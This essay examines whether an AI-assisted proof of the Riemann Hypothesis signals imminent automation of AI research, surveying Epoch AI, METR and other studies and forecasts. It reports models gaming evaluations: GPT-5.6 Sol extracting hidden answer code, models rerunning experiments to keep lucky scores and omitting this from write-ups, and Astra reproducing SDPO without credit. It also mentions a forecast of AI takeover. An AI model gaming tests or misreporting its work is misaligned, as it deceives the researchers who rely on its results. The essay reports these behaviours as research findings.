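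Robots might eventually do that work, and factories that build more factories would speed it up further. That would be a much larger change than a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, and it would have to start with the factories that exist now. According to Giella, Musk wrote on the day of Wang's essay that SpaceX had carried out a landing without AI, but suggested that this would change.

We can only guess how much time an extremely intelligent adviser could have saved. If Frisch and Peierls had had one in March 1940, along with a government willing to listen, the first bomb might have been ready in 1942 or 1943 instead of 1945. That could have changed the course of the war, but the bomb would still have taken years, whereas Alpöge and Claude needed about six weeks.

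## Whether proving theorems leads to automating AI research

AI research depends on experiments more than proving the Riemann Hypothesis did, but less than building the atomic bomb did. Much of it is reasoning and writing code, which a model can do at its own speed, but a new idea about training has to be tested on expensive chips. Wang wrote that models are "clearly going to be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research", arguing that the work demands less intellect than the proof did. Researchers had already tested AI on AI research before the proof appeared, which gives more direct evidence than that comparison. They found that AI was speeding up the work considerably, but that models working alone did poor research.

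### Why a proof checker helps in training

Companies train language models on mathematics and code partly by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and the training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the right ones. In a common version, a success scores 1 and a failure 0, and the training subtracts the average score for that problem's attempts from each score. If 2 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.125, so each success counts as +0.875 and each failure as −0.125. If all 16 fail, every score is still 0 after the subtraction, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

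This works best when marking is fast, cheap and reliable. Reliability matters most on hard problems. If only one attempt in 1,000 is right, and a grader passes it along with 1 percent of the wrong ones, about ten of every eleven rewards go to wrong attempts, and the model learns to make plausible mistakes. A Lean checker passes practically no wrong proofs, and one checked all 17 million lines of Alpöge's proof in about three minutes.

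A single score for a long attempt doesn't show which step went wrong. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this a severe bottleneck and introduces Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which also learns from written feedback such as error messages. Lean provides plenty of this feedback because it reports the line where a proof fails.

Anthropic has not published how it trained the model that Alpöge used, so outsiders can't tell how much of its skill came from this kind of practice.

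### From proofs to anything testable

Success in mathematics could carry over to other fields through the model or through the training method. Wang argues that a model intelligent enough to prove the Riemann Hypothesis is intelligent enough to do AI research. Yudkowsky argues from the training method instead. In the post that Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that the methods behind the proof should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", and that this unfortunately includes making AI better at making AI. His argument doesn't require the model behind the proof to be good at anything except mathematics, as long as a company can train another model the same way on other tasks.

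His comparison with a stock of uranium enriched to 15 percent is about this method. By the standard measure of separation work, a plant that has reached 15 percent has done more than four-fifths of the work needed to reach the 90 percent that weapons need, even though 15 is only a sixth of 90. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 percent of the isotope that matters, and removing the bulk of the rest takes most of the effort. In the same way, a company whose AI can prove the Riemann Hypothesis but not run a research project might be much closer to full automation than it looks.

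Whether the remaining work is more of the same depends on whether AI research is "definitely testable" in the way that a proof is. In principle it is, since a laboratory can train one model with a new method and another without it, and compare them. But these tests can take a lot of computing time. OpenRSI, a project that builds tests for AI research agents, lists sample tasks that take between 5,815 and 20,864 hours per run on an H100, a widely used AI chip. One of them, on the first stage of training, takes 18,432 hours. A thousand runs of that task would occupy 100,000 chips for about eight days, and a million would take 21 years.

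Laboratories reduce the cost by trying ideas on small models first. But an idea that helps a small model may not help a large one, so an AI system rewarded for improving small models may learn techniques that don't work on large ones.

Other fields vary just as much. Engineers can simulate many circuits quickly, so much of electronics falls within Yudkowsky's category. A drug trial also gives a fairly definite answer, but it takes years, and a bad attempt can harm patients. In law and public policy, people often disagree about the right answer, so no one can write a program to check it. Training on checkable tasks can't directly teach a model to do such work. Wang would be right about law and policy only if skill at proofs also brought good judgement.

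### AI research, task by task

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, named after the US government's database of occupations, divides the research of a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks. It rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Four broad kinds of work are enough to show how much the feedback varies:

| Work | What settles whether it succeeded | Cost of a trial | How to cheat |
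|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Automated tests | Usually seconds or minutes | Pass the tests without doing the job |
| Speeding up training | Time taken to reach a fixed score | Minutes for a small model, thousands of chip-hours for a large one | Tune the method to the test, or keep only lucky runs |
| Proposing new methods | Comparison with the best existing method | Often thousands of dollars or more | Lucky runs, weak comparisons, old ideas under new names |
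| Judging which results matter | Expert opinion and later research | Months or years | Write what reviewers like |

Coding is the part of AI research closest to mathematics. *Automating AI Research* (2026), published in May in Import AI, the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, argued that AI had become good enough at coding to automate a major component of AI research. It added that people increasingly let AI write the tests and check the code. But tests are much easier to fool than Lean. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tried with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. The model's score depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

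AI models have also produced good work on speeding up training, where success is measured by a number. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI-written version of a small program used in AlphaFold that performed more than 15 percent better than the best human versions. The experts who set the task said its strategy resembled the best human ones "but executed better".

The same article discusses the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed score as fast as possible. In October 2024, people introduced Muon, a new way of adjusting the model during training, which cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. AI systems are credited with helping on four recent improvements, but the article cites Muon as a deeper contribution by people. The contest measures only the time saved, so its results don't show whether an improvement came from a deep idea or many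 small adjustments. The difference matters outside the contest because companies later used Muon to train far larger models.

There is no comparable score for judging which results matter. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A model trained on such decisions would learn partly from random variation in the reviews.

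AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) judged engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Most also predicted that AI able to pass existing engineering tests would significantly speed up AI research. Both predictions have held up well.

### Can a model invent a training method?

In October, Epoch AI tested whether AI could make a discovery comparable to a recent human one, SDPO, the method for learning from error messages (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time, no internet access, and a strong existing method to improve on. They had to come up with an idea, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

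On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and with equal training time it achieved 15 percent. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all.

Both models overstated their results. When they got stuck, they reran nearly identical experiments and kept the best scores. If a useless method's score varies randomly from run to run, the best of 20 runs will on average be almost two standard deviations above the method's true average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. This kind of cheating doesn't work with Lean, which rejects a false proof every time.

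Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks.

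Astra's result is especially awkward for Wang's claim. The model solved the last unsolved problem in FrontierMath's hardest tier, yet it couldn't fully reproduce a training method that it apparently knew. Its extraordinary mathematical ability did not carry over to this piece of AI research.

The test had no human competitors, though. Epoch AI compared the models with SDPO, which its inventors had published because it worked. Most researchers with 3,000 chip-hours and no knowledge of SDPO probably wouldn't have matched it either. Fable 5's failure is also weak evidence about what Anthropic has internally, because the company deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research. The misleading write-ups weaken the case for automation more, because people have to spend time checking work they can't trust.

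### Can a model do a whole research project?

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a different design that summer in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, one question per agent, and had authors from the original teams grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it has processed before. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional money for chips, and full access to the web.

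The authors scored the papers 2 (reject) and 1 (strong reject) out of 6. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper on tables, complained that the agent had tested a few signals, found that they failed, and concluded that no signal could work.

The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. They hit no errors they couldn't resolve, although people had to fix one bug in the software that ran the agents. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected errors the agents couldn't resolve.

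The agents failed mostly at deciding what to do. Their initial ideas resembled the authors' own, but they dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers, including a separate copy of the model, identified many of the faults the human graders later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

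This is almost the reverse of what Wang's account would predict. He thinks AI has enough intelligence and mainly lacks know-how, plumbing and experimentation. These agents handled the plumbing and could run experiments, but they chose the wrong ones and drew bad conclusions from them. Wang could count good research judgement as know-how, but then the know-how AI lacks would include much of what makes someone a good scientist.

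Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They reran one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw similar failures, so the first setup probably didn't cause them. They found no significant cheating, whereas Owen and Bye did, and the agents abandoned attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them.

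The AI reviewers' accuracy could matter for training. If a model can reliably recognize bad research, a company could use its verdicts as rewards to train other models to do better research, which would put research judgement in Yudkowsky's testable category. But both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the reviewers would have recognized a good one.

### AI research inside Anthropic

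AI can speed up a company's progress without being able to do research alone. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speedup was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators were at the company from 12 August to 29 October and together did the work of roughly 2.5 full-time employees. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including the test scores of unreleased models.

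Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that the past year's progress on benchmarks appeared to equal that of the previous two years.

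The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that this score was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the gap. The earlier scores of Anthropic's models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

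METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If that is right and the rate has doubled, then without AI Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old rate. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

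AI was still mostly helping people. METR understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, though researchers described signs that this might come soon. METR's finding is compatible with the poor results that Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues reported, because people can choose the questions and throw out the bad answers while AI does the engineering.

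Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers speed up. METR was more independent than most outside evaluators, since it took no payment and kept control of its conclusions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

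In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below two and said a higher figure was plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had by 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

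### What a doubling implies

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks a doubling is a bigger change than it sounds. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) points out that models improve because of both better algorithms and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must supply all the extra progress. If they used to supply half of all progress, they must now improve three times as fast for the total to double, because 3 × ½ + ½ = 2. If they used to supply two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

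Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same compute, tripling the rate takes nine times the labour. Cotra also considers a smaller speedup, which gives a range of about four to nine times. Since good ideas get harder to find as research moves faster, she settles on a very uncertain figure of ten, as if each researcher at Anthropic did ten days' work in a day.

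Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, about 12, when asked how much the best internal model sped up their own work, but this is weak confirmation because it came from informal emoji polls on Slack. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* describes a randomized trial in which experienced programmers believed AI was making them faster, although their tasks took 19 percent longer. The trial used tools from early 2025, which were much worse, but people may still misjudge their own speed.

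The acceleration compounds only if AI increases the available research effort faster than the problems get harder. Suppose each advance makes the next one take twice as much research effort, but also gives the company AI that triples the effort it can apply. The next advance then takes two-thirds as long as the last. If the first takes a year, the endless series adds up to only three years (1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + …), so something else, such as a shortage of chips, would have to stop it. If each advance instead raises the available effort by only half, the next one takes a third longer, and progress slows down. METR's doubling doesn't establish which case applies, because it is a single change in speed and doesn't show how much each further advance will add.

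Cotra's formula is also generous about how much extra labour helps. It assumes that a hundredfold increase in labour speeds up algorithmic progress tenfold, even if the company gets no more chips for experiments. In reality, even a brilliant researcher may have to wait a month for a training run. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). But Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders can't tell how METR ruled out a shortage of compute.

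### The forecasts after METR's report

Many forecasters now expect AI research to be automated sooner than they did before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and found that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, and that near-complete automation was plausible by the end of that year.

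*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects further revised forecasts. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, shortened its timelines dramatically. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and has called for a pause. Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI will be able to take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, and says people who changed their minds sharply should have done so months earlier.

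These forecasts don't independently confirm one another, because most respond to the same report, whose best evidence is secret, and several extend a trend that began only about a year ago. They do show that informed people were already taking automated AI research very seriously, since Mowshowitz published both collections before Alpöge announced the Riemann proof.

### The sceptics' case

The technology writer Ramez Naam asked in the title of a September article, *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* If AI were greatly accelerating AI research, the effect should be visible in the models that companies release. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone fit a less dramatic account, in which there was one jump when Anthropic's Mythos appeared and a fairly steady trend otherwise. A single jump could come from one unusually successful model, so it wouldn't show that progress had become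 faster.

The reply to a sceptic who relied on the public record in September is that companies keep their newest models to themselves for a while. Once METR included Anthropic's unreleased models, a lasting change of pace fitted the data better than a single jump. This answers the sceptic, but accepting it means relying on measurements that only Anthropic and a few visitors can make.

Sceptics can still point to the estimate of 1.4 for all developers together. Anthropic may have had a slow period before late 2025, which would make an ordinary recovery look like acceleration. The company's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated and consist of well-specified tasks. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that success at tasks a program can score doesn't show that agents can handle research that no program can score. A laboratory could therefore be doubling its speed only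 on the work that is easiest to measure.

The best answer to this objection is that AI developers may not need much open-ended research. If steady optimization of measurable goals is enough to produce better models, poor judgement about what makes a good NeurIPS paper will not hold developers back for long. Kirgis and colleagues admit they don't know how much of frontier development depends on each kind of work.

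Some of the dispute is about what "recursive self-improvement" means. Dario Amodei has defined it as AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and by that definition it is clearly under way. Wang warned of a "fully unconstrained" version, in which people would no longer choose the experiments or judge the results, but neither METR nor the two tests found that happening.

### Should the proof change anyone's estimate?

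All three studies came out before 20 November, and most of the models they tested are weaker than the one Alpöge probably used. The proof is therefore new evidence of the best models' ability in mathematics, whereas the studies measured models' ability to do AI research itself.

METR's data may have covered the same model. METR's staff were at Anthropic until 29 October, and Alpöge's project had begun on 6 October with an unreleased model. If the data included that model's scores, METR's estimate already reflected most of the model's ability, and adjusting the estimate because of the proof would count that ability twice.

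The proof also doesn't show that AI agents have overcome their main weakness, which is choosing a research direction and abandoning one that has failed. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues were bad at both, though they were good at technical work. Alpöge says that he set the direction of the Riemann project himself. Nobody knows whether Claude, without him, would have dropped a bad approach or kept to it as Opus 4.8 did.

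People who thought that rising scores reflected only better test-taking should change their minds the most, because the proof was a real discovery on a problem with no answer key, and it came from the company that METR had just said was speeding up. For someone who already accepted METR's findings, a small adjustment is more reasonable. Such a person might give near-complete automation of AI research by the end of 2028 a 30 percent chance, and consider the proof one and a half times as likely if that automation is coming as if it isn't. Their new estimate should then be 39 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, but a much larger ratio would be hard to justify when the direct evidence is this recent.

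A better test would be to give a new version of Epoch AI's task and a few unpublished research questions to the model behind the proof, without deliberate limits on the model. Good results would support Wang's forecast far more than another theorem could. Wang could also supply direct evidence, since he runs one of the world's largest AI laboratories and presumably knows how much AI is speeding up its research. The press excerpts from his essay contain no such figure.
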